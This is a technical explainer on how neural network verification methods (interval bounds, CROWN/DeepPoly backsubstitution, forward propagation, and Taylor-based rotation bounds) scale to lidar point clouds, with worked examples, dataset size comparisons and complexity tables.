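# How neural network verification scales to lidar-sized inputs

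## What is being proved, and how large a lidar scan is

Neural network verification, also called certification, means proving mathematically that a neural network's output is correct for every input in a stated set. The set can be infinite, such as every scan that results when each point of a recorded laser scan moves by up to a centimetre. Testing checks only the inputs an engineer runs, so a network that passes a million tests may still fail on the next input.

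Many standard problems in neural network verification have small inputs, such as a thumbnail image or five numbers describing two aircraft. Lidar, the laser ranging sensor on many self-driving cars and robots, often produces more than 100,000 points per scan. Whether proof methods can handle such inputs depends on the property being proved and on what "size" means, since papers use the word for several different quantities.

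### The verification problem

Write f for the network, X for the input set and P for the required property of the output. The verifier has to establish that

∀ x ∈ X: P(f(x)) holds.

The annual competition for verification tools uses this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem instance as a pre-condition (the set X), a post-condition (the property P), a network and a time limit. A tool may report that the property holds or that it is violated. If it reports a violation, it must supply a counterexample, an input in X for which P fails. It may also answer "unknown" or run out of time.

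Most work concerns local robustness. Here X contains the inputs close to one recorded input, and P requires the network to assign all of them the recorded input's correct class. If the classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, P is a list of inequalities requiring the correct class's score to exceed each of the others. Each proof covers only one recorded input and its neighbours, so papers usually report a certified rate, the share of tested inputs for which the proof succeeds.

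A classifier with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof can succeed, fail or stall. Let x be a distance reading, rescaled so that the recorded value is 0, and let X be the interval from −1 to 1. The hidden neurons compute a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x), using a very common nonlinear step called the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is m = a − b + 0.5, and the classifier reports an obstacle when m is positive. At the recorded value, m is 1.5, so the classifier reports an obstacle. The smallest value of m on X is 0.5, at x = −1, so the classifier reports an obstacle throughout X and the property is true.

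Suppose a verifier uses interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. It computes that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so m is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound allows a negative m, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it pairs the smallest a with the largest b, which occur at opposite ends of X. If the verifier splits X at zero, it obtains a lower bound of 0.5 on each half, which proves the property. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.5, the property would be false, and x = −1 would be a counterexample.

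Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, as the unsplit example shows. A complete method always reaches "proved" or "false" given enough time. Methods often achieve completeness by splitting repeatedly, but this can take very long because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical verifier as enclosing the input set X in a convex shape, passing that shape through the network, and checking that every output in the resulting shape has the right class. For larger networks, the final shape also contains outputs that no input in X can produce. The check may therefore fail even when the network is robust, so an "unknown" result is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

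In practice, a tool's report that a property holds may not be sound. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Yet one 2026 entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after sampling X and searching for extreme outputs, without enclosing the set. Its developer describes such results as unsound. Even a careful proof often assumes exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a decision boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the network runs.

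### What a lidar measures and what the network receives

A lidar sends out laser pulses in known directions and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. It usually also records the intensity of each return, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used driving dataset, reports that lidar data contain less information than camera images about what an object is but locate it very accurately. The data are also sparse and typically reach only 50 to 150 metres.

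The simplest sensors scan a single plane, and the network receives a list of distances in fixed order. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, worked with a small racing car whose lidar returns 1,081 distances over 270 degrees. They trained steering controllers on 21, 41 or 61 rays and tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls of a corridor. The proof succeeded for seven of twelve controllers with 21 rays. It also succeeded for one with 41 rays, apart from two of its 100 sub-problems, which the team stopped after 24 hours. Neither 61-ray attempt finished. Bounding the network took only about a tenth of the time. The rest was spent computing the car's motion and working out which wall each ray might hit, so the network was not the only limit.

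Lidar sensors on full-sized cars stack many beams and spin. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the 64-beam sensor used to record the KITTI driving dataset. The sensor turns ten times a second and measures distance to within 2 cm. KITTI stores each turn as a point cloud, an unordered list of points, each with x, y and z coordinates and a reflectance value. Some networks take this list directly as input.

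Others take a range image, which keeps the sensor's own geometry. Each row corresponds to a vertical angle and each column to a horizontal one, and each pixel holds what came back from that direction. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, who released the Waymo dataset in this form, give the conversion from coordinates:

- range = √(x² + y² + z²)
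- azimuth (horizontal angle) = atan2(y, x)
- inclination (vertical angle) = atan2(z, √(x² + y²))

Another option is to divide space into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) and compute features for each cell that contains points. *Are We Ready for Real-Time LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving?* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2024) used voxels 5 cm wide for some networks and range images of 64 by 2,048 pixels for another. All of these three-dimensional forms remain in use. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) compares ten networks that work on points, range images, voxels or combinations of these.

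The way a scan is represented affects how hard it is to prove things about the network. In a voxel network, moving a point by a millimetre can push it across a cell boundary and change the input abruptly. The same can happen in a range image when a point crosses the edge of a pixel. A network that takes raw coordinates has no such abrupt change at its input, so it is easier to start with.

The network in much of the point cloud verification literature is PointNet, from Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*. It applies the same small network h to each point separately, producing 1,024 features per point. For each feature it then keeps only the largest value over all points, a step known as global max pooling, and a classifier g turns the 1,024 survivors into class scores:

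f({p₁, …, pₙ}) = g(max h(pᵢ) over all i).

The maximum does not depend on the order of the points, so the network's output doesn't either. Running the network takes time proportional to n. For a given cloud, at most 1,024 points supply the maxima, and the others could be removed without changing the output. A verifier cannot discard them, because once points can move, a different one may supply the maximum. The full design also contains alignment networks that rotate the input and the features. Lorenz and colleagues left these networks out because verifiers of their type cannot bound them efficiently.

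### Input sizes in proofs and in sensors

Lorenz and colleagues tested their verifier on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects such as chairs and aeroplanes. They sampled between 16 and 2,048 points from the surface of each object. The table compares those point clouds with common benchmarks and real scans. For three-dimensional clouds, the number of input values includes only x, y and z; including intensity would increase the count by a third.

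| Input | Points or rays | Input values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | – | 5 | Ladner and colleagues |
| MNIST, handwritten digit | – | 784 | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, small colour image | – | 3,072 | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, cropped colour image | – | 9,408 | Ladner and colleagues |
| VGGNet16, photograph | – | about 150,000 | Ladner and colleagues |
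| ModelNet40 clouds in proofs | 16 to 2,048 | 48 to 6,144 | Lorenz and colleagues |
| Planar lidar, verified controllers | 21 (one with 41) | 21 (one with 41) | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Planar lidar, full sensor | 1,081 | 1,081 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| nuScenes scan | about 34,000 | about 102,000 | Sun and colleagues |
| KITTI scan | about 120,000 | about 360,000 | Geiger and colleagues |
| Waymo frame, five lidars | about 177,000 | about 531,000 | Sun and colleagues |

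Two checks support the KITTI figure. Geiger and colleagues report an average file size of 1.9 megabytes, which is what 120,000 points would occupy at four 4-byte numbers each. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a later dataset built on the same recordings, lists 1,799 million points in 14,999 scans for the KITTI detection benchmark, which is also 120,000 per scan. For its own data, it lists 4,549 million points in 43,552 scans, or about 104,000 per scan.

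The figures for nuScenes vary more. Caesar and colleagues give a maximum of 1.4 million points per second at 20 turns per second, which would allow 70,000 points per turn. The average in the released data is 34,000, about half that, which fits the 32 by 1,080 grid that *CrossLiDAR* (2026), a paper on generating artificial scans, uses for the same sensor. Abou Haidar and colleagues' 2024 benchmark lists only about 22,000 points per nuScenes scan and 90,000 per SemanticKITTI scan. Pre-processing that drops or merges points would explain such a gap. A claim to have verified "a nuScenes scan" should therefore include the number of points that entered the network.

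The gap is wide on any of these counts. A KITTI scan has nearly 60 times as many points as the largest ModelNet40 cloud in the table. The competition does include two image benchmarks with input counts similar to a lidar scan's, VGGNet16 and an aerospace problem with 1.2 million inputs. But these two supply only 24 of its 3,618 instances, and their inclusion does not mean that any tool solved them.

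### Four quantities behind the word "size"

Papers on point clouds usually report the number of points, n. The number of input values also depends on the data form, and is 3n for bare coordinates and 4n with intensity. The range image of 64 by 2,048 pixels has 655,360 input values, because each pixel carries x, y, z, range and intensity. The coordinates determine the range, so a verifier that lets all five values vary separately will include pixels that no sensor could produce.

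Most methods must compute bounds for every neuron, so the number of neurons matters. The PointNet classifier that Lorenz and colleagues verified has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 neurons before pooling, or 1,344 per point. Before pooling, a cloud of 64 points gives about 86,000 neurons, a cloud of 2,048 points gives 2.75 million, and a KITTI scan would give 161 million. The number of trained weights stays at roughly 0.8 million for all three, because every point passes through the same small network. The number of weights is a common measure of a network's scale, but it is a very poor guide to how hard a large cloud is to verify.

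The remaining quantity is the number of free parameters in the input set, which is the count of numbers needed to specify a single member of X. It can be tiny even when the network is very large. One competition benchmark has networks with up to 68 million weights and only five free inputs.

For lidar, the free parameters depend on what kind of change the proof has to cover. Suppose each coordinate of each point may differ from its recorded value by up to ε, independently of all the others. Then X is a box with 3n free values, which is 360,000 for a KITTI scan. Suppose instead that the whole cloud turns about the vertical axis by an angle θ between −α and α. Every point (x, y, z) moves to

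(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z),

with the same θ for all. This set has one free parameter, whether the cloud has 64 points or 120,000. Rotation about all three axes has three. Lorenz and colleagues treat such changes in general as a function of the cloud and k parameters, and k does not grow with n.

A verifier can always enclose the rotated clouds in a box, but the box also contains many clouds that no rotation produces. A turn of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by about 87 cm. Because the box does not capture the fact that all points share one angle, the verifier must also prove the network correct on clouds in which neighbouring points on a distant pedestrian move by most of a metre in opposite directions. The network may well misclassify some of these, and then the proof fails. Splitting the input range into smaller problems also takes far less computation when there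 are few parameters. Halving the range of one angle gives two problems, whereas halving every coordinate range of a 64-point cloud gives 2¹⁹².

Real changes often fall between these cases. Errors in measured distance move each point along its own ray, which gives n free values. Rotating a stored cloud only approximates rotating the object itself, because the sensor's beams would hit different surfaces and return different points.

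Even with only one free parameter, the verifier must bound every neuron for every point. Bounding the change to the input, bounding the network and obtaining a useful answer are separate steps, and a timing for one is easy to mistake for a timing of all three. Lorenz and colleagues computed bounds on rotated clouds of up to 300,000 points, but they report complete robustness proofs only for clouds of up to 2,048 points.

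## How the cost of linear bounds grows with input size

The time and memory needed to bound a network depend mostly on how much the verifier records about each neuron. Interval bound propagation (IBP) records two numbers. More precise methods record a linear formula with up to one coefficient per input value. For a scan of 100,000 points with three coordinates each, that could be 300,000 coefficients per neuron, although in many networks nearly all of them are zero.

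### Intervals

Suppose a layer computes z′ = Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights, and each entry of z lies between a known l and a known u. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rewrite each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and carry the two through the layer separately:

- μ = (u + l)/2 and r = (u − l)/2
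- μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval. Each layer then takes two matrix products, compared with one in an ordinary run of the network (a forward pass). IBP therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, whatever the size of the network.

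Measurements support this. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained four kinds of image network with and without IBP. With IBP, training took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long and used 1.6 to 2.6 times as much GPU memory.

In PointNet, the layers before pooling need about 148,000 multiplications per point, so the total grows linearly with the number of points. For a scan of 100,000 points, these layers need about 15 billion multiplications for a forward pass and about 30 billion for interval bound propagation (IBP).

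IBP is imprecise because it does not track the dependence between neurons that share inputs, which is why it was inconclusive on the obstacle classifier in the previous section. These errors compound, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that interval widths can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

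Gowal and colleagues compensated for IBP's looseness by training networks to have tight IBP bounds, and obtained better certified results than slower methods had at the time. On a normally trained network, IBP often proves almost nothing. Xu and colleagues tested a normally trained language classifier while allowing one word to change to a synonym. IBP certified 0.6% of the test sentences, and linear bounds certified 65%. For a second type of network in the same test, both methods certified less than 1%.

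### Straight lines around a ReLU

Linear bounds keep track of the inputs that neurons share. Each neuron gets two linear formulas, one that never exceeds its value and one that never falls below it. Weighted sums of linear formulas are still linear, so a layer of the form Wz + b adds no error of its own. The ReLU is harder to bound because y = max(0, x) bends at zero.

If the verifier already knows that x lies between l and u, there are three cases. When l ≥ 0, the ReLU does nothing and y = x. When u ≤ 0, y = 0. When l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier encloses the bend between two lines:

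a·x ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with a anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* and chose the lower line's slope a to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is ((1 − a)u² + a·l²)/2. It changes linearly with a, so the best slope is always 0 or 1. It is 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise.

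The error depends on where zero falls within the neuron's input range, and a wider range does not always give a larger error. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) compare a neuron whose range is −2 to 18 with one whose range is −4 to 4. Their upper lines are 0.9x + 1.8 and 0.5x + 2. Both are furthest from the ReLU at x = 0, where the gap is 1.8 for the wider range and 2 for the narrower one.

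### Backsubstitution by hand

For example, a verifier can apply these lines to the obstacle classifier, whose output is m = a − b + 0.5, with a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x) and x between −1 and 1. IBP gave a lower bound of −0.5 on m.

Backsubstitution starts from the output formula and replaces each neuron by its lines. The input to the first ReLU, x + 1, lies between 0 and 2, so a = x + 1 exactly. The input to the second lies between −1 and 1, so b is unstable, with upper line (x + 1)/2. A lower bound on m needs an upper bound on b, because b enters with a minus sign. Substituting gives

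m ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5.

The right-hand side depends only on x. Its smallest value on the interval is 0.5, at x = −1, which proves the property without splitting the interval. This is also the true minimum of m. The bound improves on IBP because (x + 1) and (x + 1)/2 can cancel while both are still formulas in x, but not afterward.

The upper bound depends on the slope chosen for the lower line. The line b ≥ x gives m ≤ 1.5, which is again exact. The line b ≥ 0 is also valid, but it gives m ≤ x + 1.5, whose largest value is 2.5, no better than IBP.

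The last step, minimising a linear formula over a box, takes little computation even with many inputs and needs no optimisation software. The verifier sets each input to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if the coefficient is negative.

### The cubic cost of dense layers

DeepPoly and CROWN, the two best-known algorithms of this type, apply the same procedure to every neuron of a layer at once. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, write it as a matrix product. When the verifier is bounding layer ℓ and has worked back to layer k, it has a matrix of coefficients M, with one row for each neuron of layer ℓ and one column for each neuron of layer k. A second matrix, F, expresses each neuron of layer k in terms of layer k − 1. Substituting these expressions into the bounds gives the coefficients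 for layer k − 1, which are M·F.

In this section, the network has n layers, each with at most N neurons. (In the previous section, n was the number of points.) The cost builds up as follows.

1. In a dense layer, where every neuron depends on every neuron of the layer before, M and F are both N by N, so one substitution takes N³ multiplications.
2. A ReLU layer only rescales each column of M by a slope, which takes N² multiplications.
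3. Bounding layer ℓ means going back through up to ℓ layers, at a cost of about ℓN³.
4. The verifier does this for every layer, and 1 + 2 + … + n is about n²/2.

The total computation is O(n²N³) for a network with n layers of N neurons each, so doubling the depth quadruples it and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula for CROWN. *Certified but Private* (2026), which builds cryptographic proofs on top of CROWN, describes the algorithm as two nested loops. The outer loop moves forward through the layers, and the inner loop goes from each layer back to the input.

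DeepPoly and CROWN differ in details that don't change the exponents. DeepPoly also evaluates the formula at each layer on the way back and keeps the best bound it finds. CROWN can use different slopes for its upper and lower lines, so it needs two coefficient matrices. Fast-Lin, a slightly earlier method, always uses parallel lines and needs only one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on larger networks, CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin and certified input changes 19% to 26% larger.

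Measured run times can grow more slowly than the formula predicts. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, reports 10.6 seconds for a 7-layer network of width 1,024 and 37 seconds for a 6-layer network of width 2,048. The measured ratio is 3.5, while the formula predicts 5.9. Part of the difference comes from the input layer, which stays at 3,072 values while the hidden layers double in width.

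If the hidden layers keep a fixed width N and only the number of inputs D grows, the computation grows only linearly with D. This is because D enters only in the last substitution for each layer, which takes on the order of N²D operations. The cubic term applies when the hidden layers widen along with the input, as they do in a network that computes features for every point.

Memory grows more slowly than time, because an N by N matrix has N² entries. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on four-layer networks and measured a peak of 3.8 GB at width 4,096 and 14.8 GB at width 8,192, close to the expected factor of four. Doubling the depth at width 4,096 raised the peak to 16.7 GB, well above their simple memory model's prediction, so such estimates are rough. They still regard GPU memory as the practical limit on these methods.

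### Why the hidden layers dominate

Bounding the outputs of a classifier with ten outputs takes a matrix with only ten rows. If the layers have 1,024 neurons, this takes about 1% as much computation as bounding the last hidden layer. Almost all the computation goes into bounding hidden neurons.

The verifier must compute the range of each hidden neuron's input, from l to u, because the lines around that neuron's ReLU depend on it. Weng and colleagues describe doing this one layer at a time. The first layer is linear in the input, so the verifier can compute its ranges directly. These ranges fix the lines for the first set of ReLUs, which let the verifier bound the second layer, and so on, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output.

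Xu and colleagues measure the computation in forward passes, which makes the estimate easier to apply to other kinds of network. If the ranges of the hidden neurons are known, backsubstitution from the output takes the equivalent of about one forward pass per output. If backsubstitution must also compute the ranges, it takes about one forward pass per neuron in the whole network. For dense layers this agrees with the earlier formula, because a forward pass takes nN² multiplications and the network has nN neurons, which gives n²N³ multiplications in total.

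A common shortcut is to use IBP for the ranges and backsubstitution only for the output, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. For ten classes, this reduces the computation to roughly ten forward passes. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the complexity of a standard verifier as O(KM), for a constant number K of passes over M weights. This is correct for the shortcut but not for full CROWN, where the number of passes grows with the number of neurons. For a point cloud network, M must also count a shared weight once for every point that uses it.

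The shortcut loses precision, and the loss grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's hidden ranges with IBP's to divide the work between two GPUs. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network from the verification competition and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred is unlikely to prove anything about which class has the highest score.

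### A comparison with linear programming

Backsubstitution uses one lower line and one upper line per neuron. Linear programming, a general technique for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, can use all the valid lines together and so finds tighter bounds. Weng and colleagues compared the two in 2018 on an MNIST network they label 2×1024, for two layers of width 1,024. They used each method to search for the largest pixel change at which it could still prove that the correct class scores higher than the runner-up.

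Fast-Lin took 127 milliseconds per image and linear programming took 19.3 seconds, about 150 times as long, but the change that Fast-Lin could certify was 9.5% smaller. Both ran on a single processor thread, and both times include a search of up to 15 steps. The comparison favored linear programming, because Fast-Lin supplied the hidden-layer ranges and the solver ran only at the output. On a toy network with 20 neurons per layer, linear programming took 0.2 seconds with this setup and 1.7 seconds when the solver ran at every layer, while Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds.

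These times are now out of date, but linear programming is still comparatively slow. Li and colleagues needed the minimum of a relaxed network thousands of times per proof. They rejected linear programming because its solvers run mostly on the CPU, while the rest of a modern verifier runs on the GPU, and used the coefficient-by-coefficient minimum instead.

### Working forwards from the input

A verifier can also build the linear formulas in the other direction, by forward propagation. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper formula in terms of the free input values, then combines these to get the formulas for the next layer. Each formula needs one coefficient per free value, so Xu and colleagues put the total computation at about one forward pass per free value, no longer multiplied by the number of neurons.

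Propagating linear bounds forward takes 3,072 passes for a 32 by 32 colour image in which every pixel value may change. Propagating them backward from ten outputs takes ten passes, once the ranges of the hidden units are known, so most work on images uses the backward method. Forward propagation becomes attractive when the input set has few free values, and Xu and colleagues suggested it for networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as image generators.

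It is usually less precise. Xu and colleagues give the weights of a small network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. The first hidden layer applies ReLUs to 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂, and calls the results a₁ and a₂. The second applies them to 4a₁ − 2a₂ and 2a₁ + a₂, giving r₁ and r₂, and the output is r₂ − 2r₁. With zero as the lower line for every unstable ReLU, the bounds on the output are:

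| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward propagation | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backsubstitution | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The forward method gives a looser lower bound because it fixes a separate formula for each second-layer neuron before combining them. Backsubstitution combines the neurons first, so some of the a₁ terms cancel. On the language classifier mentioned above, forward propagation alone certified 60.6% of sentences with one changed word, and adding a backward pass from the output raised this modestly to 65%.

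Verifiers can also propagate zonotopes, another common way of describing sets, forwards through the network. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions in which the values can vary. The list starts with one direction for each free input value, and each unstable ReLU can add another to represent its error. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the amount of computation as the square of the width, times the number of layers, times the number of directions. The number of directions can reach the number of inputs plus the number of neurons, so the worst case is again n²N³, even if the input set has a single free value.

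### A scan of 100,000 points

If a network computes 64 features for each of 100,000 points, and every coordinate can vary independently, a verifier needs a matrix with 6.4 million rows and 300,000 columns to express the features in terms of the coordinates. Storing the full matrix at 4 bytes per number takes about 7.7 terabytes. CROWN's separate matrices for upper and lower bounds would double that.

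In PointNet, however, a point's features depend only on that point until the pooling step, so each row of the matrix has at most three nonzero coefficients. The verifier can store only those, which takes 77 megabytes, 1/100,000 the size of the full matrix.

The same structure changes the exponent of the running time. Take one substitution through a layer that maps 64 features per point to 64 new ones:

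- With ordinary dense matrices, the substitution multiplies two matrices of 6.4 million by 6.4 million, which takes 2.6 × 10²⁰ multiplications. The cost is cubic in the number of points.
- If the code applies the shared 64 by 64 weights to each point but still keeps a coefficient for every pair of feature and point, it takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵. The cost is quadratic.
- If the code also skips the coefficients that must be zero, it takes 2.6 × 10¹⁰. The cost is linear.

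All three versions compute the same bounds, apart from rounding. Müller and colleagues formalize the general idea with dependence sets. A neuron's dependence set contains the earlier neurons that can influence it, and a verifier needs coefficients only for those. General-purpose matrix code ignores this structure. They report that earlier GPU verifiers that relied on such code ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, which PointNet reaches with fewer than 130 points.

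Pooling combines the points, so each of the 1,024 pooled features may depend on every point, based on how the verifier relaxes the maximum. The matrix from pooled features to coordinates then has 1,024 rows and 300,000 columns and takes about 1.2 GB. The intermediate matrices are larger. At the layer with 128 features per point, the matrix has 12.8 million columns, and its 1,024 rows take 52 GB. A verifier can avoid storing the whole matrix at once by processing the points in groups, because the columns for one point do not affect those for another.

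Computing linear bounds still takes time linear in the number of points, but with a much larger constant than IBP. Using backsubstitution to bound all 134 million neurons before pooling takes about 1.8 trillion multiplications for the scan, or 18 million per point. If a layer of 512 neurons follows the pooling, each of them needs its own pass back through all the points, which adds another 7.6 trillion multiplications.

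Range images fall in between. In a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, each neuron depends on a 3 by 3 patch of the layer before, and the patch widens by two pixels with every further layer. After ten such layers, a neuron depends on up to 21 by 21 pixels. For an image of 64 by 2,048 pixels with five values each and 64 features per pixel, the full matrix of coefficients would take 22 terabytes, and the part that can be non-zero takes about 74 GB. The memory needed for that part grows linearly with the number of pixels but rises quickly with depth. If an early layer compares each point with all the others, almost every coefficient can be non-zero, so there is no such saving.

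### One rotation angle instead of 300,000 coordinates

If the input set contains only rotations of the scan about the vertical axis, the coordinates depend on the angle θ through sines and cosines. The verifier must first bound each coordinate between two linear functions of θ. Every neuron then has a lower and an upper bound of the form cθ + d.

When all the points turn together, forward propagation needs only one coefficient per formula, however large the scan. The 1.2 GB matrix for the pooled features shrinks to 1,024 numbers, or 4 kilobytes. The whole computation takes a handful of forward passes, not many more than IBP, and the bounds still reflect that the points turn together. If the measured distances also had independent errors, each formula would again need about 100,000 coefficients.

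Backsubstitution speeds up much less. The verifier must still bound every hidden neuron, and it must trace each formula back through the layers to the coordinates before it can replace them with the angle θ. But the bounds become tighter, because contributions from different points can cancel once they all depend on the same angle.

The table shows how the time each method takes changes when the number of points doubles and the number of layers stays the same. "Wide dense layers" are dense layers whose width grows in proportion to the number of points.

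| Method | Layers | Input set | Time when the points double |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Per-point | Any | 2 times |
| IBP | Wide dense | Any | 4 times |
| Backsubstitution | Wide dense | Any | 8 times |
| Backsubstitution, all coefficients stored | Per-point | Any | 4 times |
| Backsubstitution, zeros skipped | Per-point | Any | 2 times |
| Forward propagation | Wide dense | Every coordinate free | 8 times |
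| Forward propagation | Wide dense | One angle | 4 times |
| Forward propagation | Per-point | One angle | 2 times |

Growth can thus be cubic, quadratic or linear, depending on the type of layer, the input set and whether the code skips the zeros. Estimating the time for a lidar scan from a dense image network's timing therefore requires checking which case applies before multiplying by the ratio of the input sizes, or by its cube.

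## Bounding rotations and other transformations of a whole scan

Before analyzing the network, a verifier that handles rotations must bound each coordinate of each point with linear functions of the angle. The previous section took these bounds as given. 3DCertify, the verifier by Lorenz and colleagues, includes two methods for finding them, DeepG3D and Taylor3D.

Suppose the transformation has k parameters θ, each with a known range. For a coordinate c(θ), such as x cos θ − y sin θ, the verifier looks for weights w and constants b such that

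w₁·θ + b₁ ≤ c(θ) ≤ w₂·θ + b₂ for every θ in the range.

The closer together the two lines are, the fewer impossible scans the rest of the proof has to cover. The lines then go to a separate network verifier, and more than one verifier can use them. For rotations of up to 1° about the vertical axis, Lorenz and colleagues used Taylor3D's lines to certify 97.8% of objects with DeepPoly and 95.7% with Xu and colleagues' LiRPA software.

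### DeepG3D: sampling and optimisation

DeepG3D extends DeepG, a method for rotated, shifted and scaled images that Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, published in 2019. DeepG treats the whole transformation as a single function, because carrying bounds through each sine, product and sum in turn adds some error at every operation. It finds a lower line in three steps:

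1. It picks parameter values at random, evaluates the function at each, and solves a small linear programme for the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Between samples, the line may still rise above the true curve. DeepG bounds the largest such violation by dividing the parameter range into cells. For each cell, it takes the violation at the centre and adds the most it could grow before the cell's edge, given a bound on the slope. It keeps splitting the cell with the highest total until the bound is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation it has found.
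3. It lowers the line by that bound.

Balunović and colleagues work through an example with one pixel of an image that rotates by 0 to 45 degrees. They use five sampled angles φ, in radians, to fit the line 1.07 − 0.90φ as a lower bound on the pixel's value. A search over the full range finds that the line exceeds the pixel's value by up to 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. They therefore lower the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid bound at every angle in the range.

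More samples and a smaller tolerance bring DeepG's lines closer to the best possible ones, but the running time grows much more than the share of images certified. For images rotated by up to 2° and scaled by up to 5%, DeepG took 1.2 seconds and certified 96.5% with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it took 46.1 seconds and certified 98.2%.

Lorenz and colleagues kept this procedure and supplied the derivatives of the three-dimensional transformations. DeepG3D repeats the procedure for every coordinate of every point.

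### Taylor3D: a tangent and a bounded remainder

Taylor3D involves no search. It takes the tangent to the curve at the midpoint t of the range and bounds how far the curve can stray from it. For one parameter, Taylor's theorem gives

c(θ) = c(t) + c′(t)(θ − t) + ½ c″(ξ)(θ − t)²

for some ξ between t and θ. The exact ξ is unknown, but it must lie in the parameter range. The verifier therefore puts the whole range in place of both ξ and θ and evaluates the last term, the remainder, with interval arithmetic. Adding the lowest and highest possible remainders to the tangent gives two parallel lines. With k parameters, the remainder is a sum over k² second derivatives.

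Lorenz and colleagues give the example of the point (1, 1, 1), which may turn about the vertical axis by anything from −90° to 90°. The midpoint is 0. The new x coordinate is cos θ − sin θ, its tangent is 1 − θ, with θ in radians, and the remainder is ½(−cos ξ + sin ξ)θ². Over this range:

- cos ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sin ξ between −1 and 1, so −cos ξ + sin ξ lies between −2 and 1.
- θ² lies between 0 and π²/4.
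- Half their product lies between −π²/4, about −2.47, and π²/8, about 1.23.

The bounds on the new x coordinate are therefore

1 − θ − 2.47 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 − θ + 1.23.

The new y coordinate has the tangent 1 + θ and the same remainder bounds. The z coordinate stays at 1 and needs no remainder.

These bounds are sound but very loose. The true remainder for x ranges only from −1.57 to 0. At −90°, the upper line allows x′ to reach 3.80, although no rotation can move this point more than 1.41 from the axis. Much of the looseness arises because interval arithmetic treats cos ξ, sin ξ and θ² as independent, even though all three depend on the same angle.

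The remainder shrinks with the square of the range, so the method works much better for small rotations. The table gives the average vertical gap between the lower and upper bounds on x′ for this point, calculated from the formulas above.

| Range of rotation | Best possible lines | Taylor3D | Interval arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.00 |
| ±3° | 0.00137 | 0.00144 | 0.106 |
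| ±1° | 0.000152 | 0.000155 | 0.0351 |

Taylor3D gives looser bounds than a plain interval at ±90°, but at ±1° the gap between its bounds is less than 2% wider than the best possible and over 200 times narrower than the interval. Lorenz and colleagues divided larger rotations into 2° steps, each covering ±1°, so DeepG3D had almost no room to tighten the bounds further.

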